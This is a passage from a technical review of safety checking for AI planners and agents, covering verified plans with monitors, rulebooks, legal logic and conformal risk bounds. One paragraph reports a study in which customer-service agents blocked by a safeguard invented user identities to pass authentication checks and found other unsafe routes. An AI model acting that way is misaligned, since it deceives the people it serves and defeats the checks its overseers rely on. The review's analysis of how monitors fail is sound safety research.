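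The improvement in task success is more informative. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 44% of the time with an unverified plan, 46% with a verified plan, 50% when sub-plans were added and 60% when the monitor was added too. For Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding rates were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%. Most of the gain came with the monitor, but He and colleagues did not test the monitor with an unverified plan, so it is unclear how much verification contributed to the final result.

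Verification can catch a required step that is missing from a plan, which blocking individual calls cannot do. For example, a Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block forbidden calls but cannot make the agent read the file back, whereas Dafny can reject a plan in which some path ends without that step.

Soteria can also reduce the number of tasks completed. On Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without safeguards, although it broke rules in more than half of those. With Soteria it completed 18.6%. Soteria raised the cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from 3.1 cents to about 12.5, because it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, it more than halved the cost of using Opus.

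### Training planners on the checker's verdicts

A planner that has learned from a checker should need fewer repairs. SafeGen-LLM trains a planner this way, and Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) do the same in *SLoSa*, aiming for models small enough to run on a robot. Both methods first train a model on plans that passed the check. The model then generates several plans for each problem, and the checker's verdicts determine their rewards. Training makes the plans with higher rewards in each group more likely.

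SafeGen-LLM gives partial rewards to plans that break a rule. The later the violation occurs, measured against the length of a known solution, the larger the reward. If progress were measured against the length of the model's own plan, the model could improve its score by writing shorter plans. For example, a five-step plan that failed at step 5 would get full marks for progress.

The choice of training problems also matters. Xu and colleagues kept only problems where the added safety rule made the original plan fail but left another solution. After supervised training on these problems, a small model succeeded 59% of the time, and 0.8% of its goal-reaching plans broke a rule. When trained on the same amount of data without safety rules, it succeeded 3.5% of the time, and 80% of its goal-reaching plans broke a rule.

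Both teams tested Qwen3-14B on new problems in four simple domains, including stacking blocks and ferrying cars. In SafeGen-LLM, its average success rate rose from 1% to 87% after supervised training and 95.5% after reinforcement learning. In SLoSa, it rose from 0% to 67% and then 76%. The two sets of results can't be used to rank the methods, because the problems differed and half of SLoSa's prompts were in ordinary language.

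Most of the trained models' failed plans included an action whose precondition did not hold, and few were recorded as breaking a safety rule. However, SLoSa's checker tests preconditions first and stops at the first failure, so some of those plans may also have been unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on only 26.5% of SLoSa's problems and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31%, but the models could not write out their reasoning before answering.

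A trained planner still needs its plans checked when it is in use. Fan and colleagues raised their trained model's success rate to 97.5% with SafePilot, a system that sends the model the errors the checker finds. The trained model averaged 1.16 attempts per problem. The untrained model reached 25% and averaged 4.13 attempts.

### Rules that rank plans

A yes-or-no check doesn't help when every available plan breaks a rule. A car behind a broken-down lorry may have to choose between crossing a lane line and passing too close. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) therefore scores how badly a plan breaks each rule. The score for a speed limit might be the time spent above it, and the score for harm to people might be the energy of the impact.

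A rulebook combines these rules with an order of priority. Two rules can have different priorities or the same priority, or the designer can leave their order open. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, x breaks some higher-priority rule less badly.

In one example, a car has four possible paths at an obstacle. Path A is blocked, path B squeezes past within the lane, and paths C and D cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Each path is longer than the one before. Avoiding a blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest, with lane keeping and clearance between them in no fixed order. Every other path beats A, and C beats D because it is shorter. B cannot be ranked against C or D until somebody decides whether lane keeping matters more than clearance. If it does, B is best. Otherwise, C is best.

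Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in nuTonomy's self-driving cars. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". They argue that public regulation, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability. One fixed priority order may not be enough, since the driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) allows priorities to change with the situation.

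Debreu proved that no single score can represent strict priorities when violations vary continuously. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) avoids this problem by counting each rule as either met or broken. Meeting a rule earns more points than meeting all lower-priority rules combined, so three rules could be worth 4, 2 and 1 points. Among plans that meet the same rules, the method prefers the one with the best average margin across all rules. It can therefore choose a worse crash over a milder one if the ride is smoother.

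Speed is another reason for compromise. A planner that works through priorities in strict order has to solve several optimisation problems every time it replans. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) combines them into one problem, with much larger penalties for breaking more important rules. Solving it took a median of 28 milliseconds, but this method no longer guarantees the order of priorities. Suppose the penalty for a safety violation is 1,000 times its square and the penalty for a comfort violation is its square. A safety violation of 0.01 then adds 0.1 to the total penalty. The planner would accept that if it reduced a comfort violation from 1 to 0.9, because the comfort penalty would fall by 0.19. The paper's planner uses a penalty even for collision avoidance.

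In 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic, the planner followed 16 safety and traffic rules about as well on average as the human drivers had. It did worse than they did on some rules, including the speed limit, where it was 2.3 percentage points lower.

### Legal rules with exceptions

Legal rules often have exceptions, and some apply only after another rule has been broken. Defeasible deontic logic can represent both. It is "deontic" because it deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and "defeasible" because a stronger rule can override a weaker one. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) used this logic in the Legislated Planner. They tested the planner on a simulated arm pushing a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off limits unless a sign turns green. The sign turns green when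 the cube reaches a checkpoint without having broken the law. A cube that enters the centre illegally must leave it.

The planner grows a tree of possible pushes, and a learned world model predicts the result of each. Small networks called probes extract the cube's position from these predictions, and the logic determines whether that position is legal. The planner removes illegal pushes from the tree and normally takes the first plan that reaches the goal. If no plan reaches it, the planner takes the one that ends nearest. The task therefore does have a written objective, and the experiment tests only how well legal rules can constrain the search.

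Over 400 runs, the arm obeyed the law 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as the same planner without the legal rules. But it reached the goal in only 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% without the rules. Another version, which penalised each violation by the equivalent of half a cell's width of progress, reached the goal in 95.8% of runs. However, it kept the cube out of the centre while the centre was forbidden in only 44.8% of runs, compared with 65.5% when the planner removed illegal pushes.

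Many violations came from errors in perception and prediction. The predicted position of the cube was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average, and in 1% of pushes by at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell. With exact positions, the arm obeyed the law in 93% of runs. The same errors triggered unnecessary corrections, as 68 of the 129 orders to leave the centre were given when the cube was not in it. Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7% and also improved success.

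The other difficulty was turning a legal judgement into a physical limit. "The cube must not enter the centre cell" could refer to the cube's midpoint or to any part of it, and could apply throughout each push or only when the cube is at rest. For the same 400 runs, compliance with this rule was 65.5% if no part of the cube was allowed to enter at any time, and 97.8% if only the midpoint counted and only at rest. Waldner and colleagues recommend that each law come with the physical definition its drafters had in mind, so that engineers do not have to choose one.

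### Wrong rules, wrong models and blocked steps

A formal rule can be valid but mean the wrong thing. If a language model swaps the two events in the scraping rule, the rule will require the robot to stack a plate before scraping it. The checker will then reject the correct order and pass a plan that never scrapes the plate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a test in which 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations into PDDL were valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but a checker cannot detect such an error because it has only the formal rule. People can look for errors by testing the rule on plans they have already judged, including some that should fail.

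Even a correct rule can fail if the checker's model of the world is wrong. In the model, scraping a plate makes it clean enough to stack, but a real plate may still have dried egg on it. When Xu and colleagues tried SLoSa on a real robot arm, the checker accepted 19 plans for stacking blocks, but the arm failed to complete 5 of them because it placed blocks imprecisely or could not reach high enough. Soteria's monitor can detect when a tool's result contradicts its contract, but only after the agent has called the tool.

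Blocking one action can also leave the task unsafe or unfinished. If a rule stops the robot from stacking a greasy plate, the robot might put the plate on a chair, which no rule forbids. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a safeguard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some invented user identities to get past authentication checks, and others found different unsafe routes.

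That finding comes from a single study, and enforcement does not always reduce success. Agent-C, another system in the survey, gives the agent a permitted way to continue, as Soteria does. It replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one instead of only blocking it. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Passing the check and clearing the table well

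A plan can obey every rule and still be bad. A plan in which the robot never touches the plates obeys the scraping rule. Adding the goal that every plate must be stacked rules out that plan, but the checker still gives a slow, noisy plan the same verdict as a quick, quiet one. Xu and colleagues left plan length out of SLoSa's reward for successful plans because they wanted to increase the number of plans the checker accepted, not to find the shortest ones.

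A rulebook can rank the quieter plan higher only if somebody has written a rule about noise and given it a priority. Otherwise the preference has to come from the base policy, as it does in rejection sampling.

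## Bounding the risk that an unsafe plan is accepted

Formal rules do not cover every danger at the dinner table. Nobody has a formula for a stack of bowls that is about to topple, so the robot needs a learned check for such cases. The check returns a safety score, but a score of 0.93 does not mean that 93% of plans with that score are safe. To convert the score into a probability, a designer has to compare it with plans that people have already labelled.

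### From a score to an error rate

Split conformal prediction bounds this risk with very few assumptions. The designer splits the labelled data, trains the check on one part and sets its threshold on the other. Suppose the second part contains 99 unsafe plans, and the designer wants the check to accept at most 10% of unsafe plans. The check should then accept a new plan only if its safety score is higher than the 90th smallest of those 99 plans' scores.

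This works if the 99 unsafe plans and a new one from the same source are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new plan's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the 90th smallest of the other scores only if at least 90 of them are below it, so its rank must be between 91 and 100. The chance of that is 10 in 100, or 10%, and ties can only lower it.

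In general, with n labelled cases and an error level of α, the threshold is the score at rank

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 unsafe plans and an error level of 1%, k is 99, so a new plan must outscore every unsafe plan in the set. At 0.1%, k would be 100, but the set has only 99 scores. The designer needs at least 999 unsafe plans for that level, and at least 9,999 for an error level of one in 10,000.

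The derivation does not require the check to distinguish safe plans from unsafe ones. If the check scored plans at random, the threshold would still let through only 10% of unsafe plans, but it would also reject 90% of safe ones.

### Robots that ask for help

In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction in KnowNo, a robot planner that asks a person for help when an instruction is ambiguous. They calibrated it on correct actions instead of unsafe plans. Samani and Atkeson point out that the robot cannot verify which meaning of an ambiguous instruction the user intended.

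KnowNo's language model gives each possible next action a probability. For each example instruction, the error score is 1 minus the probability of the correct action. Suppose there are 99 examples and the 90th smallest error score is 0.85. For a new instruction, the planner keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.15 (1 minus 0.85), and this set contains the correct action at least 90% of the time. If someone tells the robot to put a glass away, the model might give 0.62 to the dishwasher, 0.30 to the cupboard and less than 0.05 to each other action. The planner keeps the first two, so the robot asks the person which one to take. The robot acts without asking when only one action remains.

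*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) describes how to extend this to a task with many steps. The error score for a task comes from its worst step, where the model gave the correct action its lowest probability. A single threshold then keeps the correct action at every step in at least 90% of tasks. A separate 90% guarantee for each step would be much weaker, because a long task gives many chances for an error.

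A stricter guarantee makes the robot ask more often, so Wang and colleagues fine-tune the language model to leave fewer actions in the set. The usual training loss raises the probability of the correct action. They add a penalty equal to the amount by which the probability of the most likely incorrect action exceeds the threshold. This penalty applies mainly when the correct action is already in the set. The threshold depends on the model, so they recalculate it at intervals during training.

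They tested this on the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a small language model, which directed an agent in a simulated grid on missions such as placing a ball next to a key. They used 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing. The table gives percentages.

| Target for correct plans | Steps with a request for help, usual loss | Steps with a request for help, CoFineLLM | Missions without any request, usual loss | Missions without any request, CoFineLLM |
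|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 76.3 | 92.2 |
| 90 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| 95 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 41.2 | 49.8 |
| 96 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 37.8 | 38.3 |

The benefit almost disappears at the strictest target. Both versions produced correct plans in 96% to 99% of missions, more often than required, so at the lower targets they probably asked for help more often than they had to. Before fine-tuning, the same model met the guarantee but needed help at every step, because its threshold was so low that all six possible actions stayed in the set.

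### What the probability averages over

The 90% is an average over all the tasks the robot might get, so the failures can all fall on one dangerous kind of task. If one instruction in ten involves a knife, a planner that gets all of those wrong and everything else right still meets a 90% guarantee. To guarantee anything about knife tasks, the designer needs a separate set of them with labels.

The average is also taken over random draws of the calibration set. Across sets of 99 cases, the true error rate varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a robot calibrated on one set could run for years with a 14% error rate. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

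Exchangeability fails when a safety filter changes which states the robot visits. In experiments by Römer and colleagues, the barrier filter pushed the arm into unfamiliar states. Suppose a check accepts 5% of unsafe plans in familiar states and 50% in unfamiliar ones. If 1% of the unsafe plans used for calibration came from unfamiliar states, the check accepts about 5.5% of unsafe plans overall. If the filter raises that share to 30%, the same check with the same threshold accepts 18.5%. The designer can collect new cases with the filter running, but a new threshold changes the filter's interventions and therefore which states the robot visits.

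KnowNo largely avoids this problem because a person helps keep the robot on the correct plan. In the calibration tasks, each step follows correct earlier steps. In use, as long as the set contains the correct action, either the robot takes it or the person picks it, so the next step also follows correct earlier steps. A filter that substitutes its own action does not return the robot to the states used for calibration.

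The outcomes a robot records in use are also a skewed sample. Samani and Atkeson note that a system observes outcomes only for the proposals it uses or checks, so a robot has no record of whether a discarded plan would have broken a glass. They recommend checking a random sample and weighting each outcome by the inverse of its chance of being observed. For example, if a person reviews one accepted plan in 20, each fault found counts as 20. Evidence about discarded plans has to come from simulation or tests before the robot enters service.

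The guarantee no longer holds when plans are selected by score, even if the states stay the same, because it applies to one plan at a time. If a threshold accepts 10% of unsafe plans, at least one of 16 independent unsafe plans will pass 81% of the time.

The designer can fix this by calibrating the threshold on sets of plans instead of single plans. In each of 99 scenes, the designer draws 16 plans, labels them and records the highest safety score among the unsafe ones, or the lowest possible score if none are unsafe. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these 99 scores. In at least 90% of new scenes, no unsafe plan then passes, so the planner can use any rule to choose among the plans that do. This method takes 1,584 labels instead of 99, and its higher threshold rejects more safe plans.

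### A risk limit for any model

Conformal calibration as used here limits the share of unsafe plans that pass. A user may care more about the share of accepted plans that are unsafe, which also depends on how often the base policy proposes unsafe plans. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, limit that share by adding a constrained optimisation step to an existing model:

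minimise J(u) subject to P(cᵢ(u) < 0 | o) ≤ rᵢ for every i

These are chance constraints, and the user sets each limit rᵢ. The probability depends on o, the result of a learned check called the safety classifier.

To find out how far to trust the verdict, Kim and colleagues run the classifier on labelled cases, which they call internal test data, and apply Bayes' rule. This gives the same formula as for GPT-4's checks of Blocksworld plans, but for the unsafe share of accepted plans. With f as the false acceptance rate, a as the share of safe cases that the classifier accepts, and q as the share of all plans that are unsafe, known as the prior, it is:

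P(unsafe | accepted) = fq / (fq + a(1 − q))

Suppose the classifier accepts 10 of 1,000 unsafe cases and 900 of 1,000 safe ones. If the share of plans that are unsafe, q, is 20%, the probability that an accepted plan is unsafe is 0.28%, which meets a limit of 1%. If q is 90%, the probability is 9.1%, which exceeds the limit, so no plan may be accepted. A designer who deliberately collects equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, as Kim and colleagues did for their robot experiment, cannot estimate q from those cases alone.

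The system also trains the classifier on the internal test data, so the counts make the classifier look better than it is. Conformal prediction avoids this by using fresh cases. Kim and colleagues instead add a safety margin, ξ, in a step they call conservative testing. The classifier computes one score for "safe" and one for "unsafe" and returns the verdict with the higher score. The top line of the formula counts an unsafe case as accepted if changing the scores by up to ξ could lead the classifier to accept it. The bottom line counts a case as accepted only if no such change could lead the classifier to reject it.

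In the example, the margin might raise the number of accepted unsafe cases in the top line from 10 to 30. In the bottom line, it might leave 800 safe and 4 unsafe cases. With q at 20%, the estimated risk is then

(0.03 × 0.2) / (0.004 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.94%

so the plan still meets the 1% limit, but barely.

The proof relies on neural networks giving similar scores to similar inputs. If every possible case is close enough to a labelled case of the same kind, the two cases' scores differ by at most ξ. The adjusted counts then cover new cases as well as memorised ones. The required size of ξ depends on the gaps between the labelled cases and on how fast the classifier's scores can change as the input changes.

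Training the classifier poses another difficulty. A tiny change in its scores can switch the system from one plan to another, so the loss jumps and has no useful gradient. Kim and colleagues replace it with:

(minimum over u of [P(u) + λL(u)] − minimum over u of P(u)) / λ

Here L is the loss, P is the objective plus penalties for broken constraints, and λ is a small positive number. Suppose plan A has P = 1 and a loss of 5, and plan B has a loss of 3. The true loss drops from 5 to 3 as soon as B's P falls below 1. With λ = 0.1, the replacement falls steadily from 5 to 3 as B's P goes from 1.2 to 1, which gives training a signal to lower B's P. The replacement approaches the true loss as λ shrinks and the penalties grow.

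A user can change the risk limit after training. The system raises or lowers every score for "safe" by the same amount until the estimated risk matches the new limit. The researchers warn that performance can suffer if the new limit is far from the one used in training.

### Three experiments, one written objective

The framework has a place for J, but only one of the three experiments put a measure of quality there.

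| Experiment | What J measured | How the system chose among plans that passed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | Revenue | A solver maximised predicted revenue | Make none of the product |
| Safety Gym | Only whether the robot used the fallback | Sampled from the driving policy | Brake |
| Text generation | Only whether the model refused | Picked at random from up to 16 answers | A standard refusal |

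In production planning, the system decided each hour how much of four products to make. Demand came from real records of electricity use and weather in New York, scaled from 0 to 10. Revenue was calculated with a formula that lowers a product's price as output exceeds demand. The system also had to stay within its supply of materials and stop making any product whose demand was below 3, although it could not know demand in advance. At similar revenue, it broke the demand rule up to 28 times less often than the alternatives, and violations stayed below the chosen limit. The cases for the final risk estimate came from a different year than the training cases, because there were too few to reuse them and correct for the reuse with a reasonable margin.

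In Safety Gym, a set of simulated safety tasks, a robot drove to a series of goals among hazards. J was zero for every ordinary action and positive for the fallback, which was to stand still. This is nearly the feasibility problem "minimize 0", except that the robot could stand still only if no ordinary action passed the check. The system discretised the possible actions, kept those that passed and sampled one in proportion to its probability under the driving policy. For a single action, this gives the same distribution as rejection sampling. The policy had been trained with a reward for reaching goals, but that reward did not directly affect the choice of action.

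The robot collided 3 times in 10 million actions. PPO-Lagrangian, an established method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, collided 1,000 to 3,000 times at equal reward. Three collisions are consistent with a true rate of up to about 8 in 10 million, so the improvement is large even after allowing for chance. Some of the improvement may come from the fallback, which PPO-Lagrangian lacked. A hand-written rule also triggered the fallback whenever the sensors indicated the robot was inside a hazard.

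The text experiment used OPT-1.3B, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to be helpful and harmless. The model generated 16 candidate answers to each prompt, and the classifier classified each one. According to the appendix, J was zero for all 16 and positive only for the refusal "Sorry, I can't answer this question", so helpfulness did not affect which accepted answer the user got. At similar helpfulness, harmful answers were up to 3 times rarer than with earlier methods. The cost model from *Safe RLHF* was used both to label the training cases and to grade the results, so "harmful" means harmful according to that model.

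The risk estimate in this experiment applies to candidates, but a user sees one answer per prompt, and the rates of unsafe candidates and unsafe answers can differ widely. Suppose that for 900 of 1,000 prompts, all 16 candidates are safe and pass, while for the other 100, all 16 are unsafe and one passes. Then 100 of the 14,500 accepted candidates (0.7%) are unsafe, but 10% of users get an unsafe answer. In the experiment, the share of harmful answers stayed below the chosen limit. A guarantee for each prompt would require calibrating the whole selection, as with the 16 plans above.

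### How much the special training adds

Two of the experiments amount to filtering, so the most informative comparison is with plain rejection sampling. In Safety Gym, the researchers tested a version that used a classifier trained in the ordinary way to predict the labels, with no further training of the driving policy and no conservative testing during training. It did not reach the lowest collision rates that the full method achieved. The two differed in several ways at once, so we cannot tell from this test whether the better classifier, the margin or the retrained policy was responsible for the difference.

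In text generation, the full method's advantage depended on how the classifier used for rejection sampling was trained. To avoid overfitting, the full method trained only a small set of weights added to its classifier, a technique called low-rank adaptation. It did better than rejection sampling with a classifier trained the same way. Against rejection sampling with a classifier whose weights were all trained, Kim and colleagues report an improvement at strict risk limits. It is unclear from the appendix whether the rejection-sampling versions picked an accepted answer at random or took the one with the highest helpfulness score, which would affect any comparison of helpfulness.

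So a designer with a good classifier and no written objective may get much of the framework's benefit from ordinary rejection sampling, at least when the risk limit is not very strict. The framework also lets the designer set the risk limit in advance, whereas rejection sampling requires trying different thresholds and measuring the risk of each. A conformal threshold, set on fresh cases, is a simpler way to fix a false acceptance rate in advance.

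### The amount of data a smaller error needs

Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of labelled cases needed to keep both error rates, for unsafe cases accepted and safe cases rejected, at or below α:

expected number of cases ≤ A·α^(−2n)

A is a constant, and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation and an action together. Halving the error multiplies the bound by 2^(2n), which is 16 for two dimensions and about a million for ten. In Safety Gym, each observation has 60 numbers and each action has 2, so halving the error would multiply the bound by about 2 × 10³⁷.

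The proof draws a ball of radius ζ around each labelled case and labels everything in a safe case's ball "safe". Mistakes can then occur only within ζ of the border between safe and unsafe, so the error shrinks in proportion to ζ. The number of balls needed to cover the n-dimensional space grows as ζ^(−n). The probability that a random case lands in a given ball may be as low as a multiple of ζⁿ, so it can take up to about ζ^(−n) draws to get a case in that ball. Multiplying the number of balls by the draws needed for each gives a bound on the total number of draws that grows as ζ^(−2n).

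This multiplication overcounts, because the planner waits for all the balls at the same time. Counting the waits together brings the exponent down to −n, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the error then takes roughly 4 times as many cases in two dimensions and 1,000 times as many in ten. In 62 dimensions it still takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ times as many, which is more than anyone could collect.

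This is an upper bound, so less data could still give good results. Real situations fill only a small part of the 62-dimensional space, and ten million cases were enough for the results above. In a separate test in Safety Gym, a score combining reward and collisions improved when Kim and colleagues increased the number of cases from 10,000 to ten million.

However, that test does not confirm the exponent, and part of the improvement may come from how the researchers set the margin, ξ. They made it inversely proportional to the number of cases, so it fell from 10 to 0.01. Under the theory, the margin must cover the gaps between cases. If the cases were spread over all 62 dimensions, a thousand times as many would narrow the gaps by only about 11%. Shrinking the margin a thousandfold would be justified if the cases varied along a single dimension, or if the classifier's scores became much less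 sensitive to its input.

### Assumptions behind the risk limit

The guarantee holds only if several conditions are met, and some would be hard to meet in a home:

- *Enough labelled failures.* The ten million cases in Safety Gym included five million that ended in a hazard within 60 steps. Collecting them took 300 to 500 million simulated steps. A household robot could gather that many accidents only in simulation, and the simulator would have to model spills and breakages accurately.
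- *Cases that match actual use.* During training in Safety Gym, the researchers kept replacing old cases with new ones from the updated policy. For the final tests they used a fixed set.
- *A large enough margin.* Kim and colleagues treat ξ as a setting to tune, and it may be smaller than the proof requires.
- *A correct prior.* If unsafe plans are more common than the designer assumes, the true risk is higher than the estimate.
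- *A clear line between safe and unsafe.* The data bound assumes that each combination of situation and action is always safe or always unsafe. In Safety Gym, the label depended on the next 60 steps, which the policy chose partly at random, so the same action could be safe once and unsafe the next time.
- *A safe fallback.* The system must have something harmless to do when nothing passes.

In the Safety Gym experiment, the measure of constraint violations leaves out the steps on which the robot used its fallback, braking, so the risk limit does not cover those steps. The fallbacks in the other two experiments, making none of a product and refusing to answer, always meet the constraints. Braking is less certain to be harmless, since a robot that stops in a doorway may trip someone walking through.
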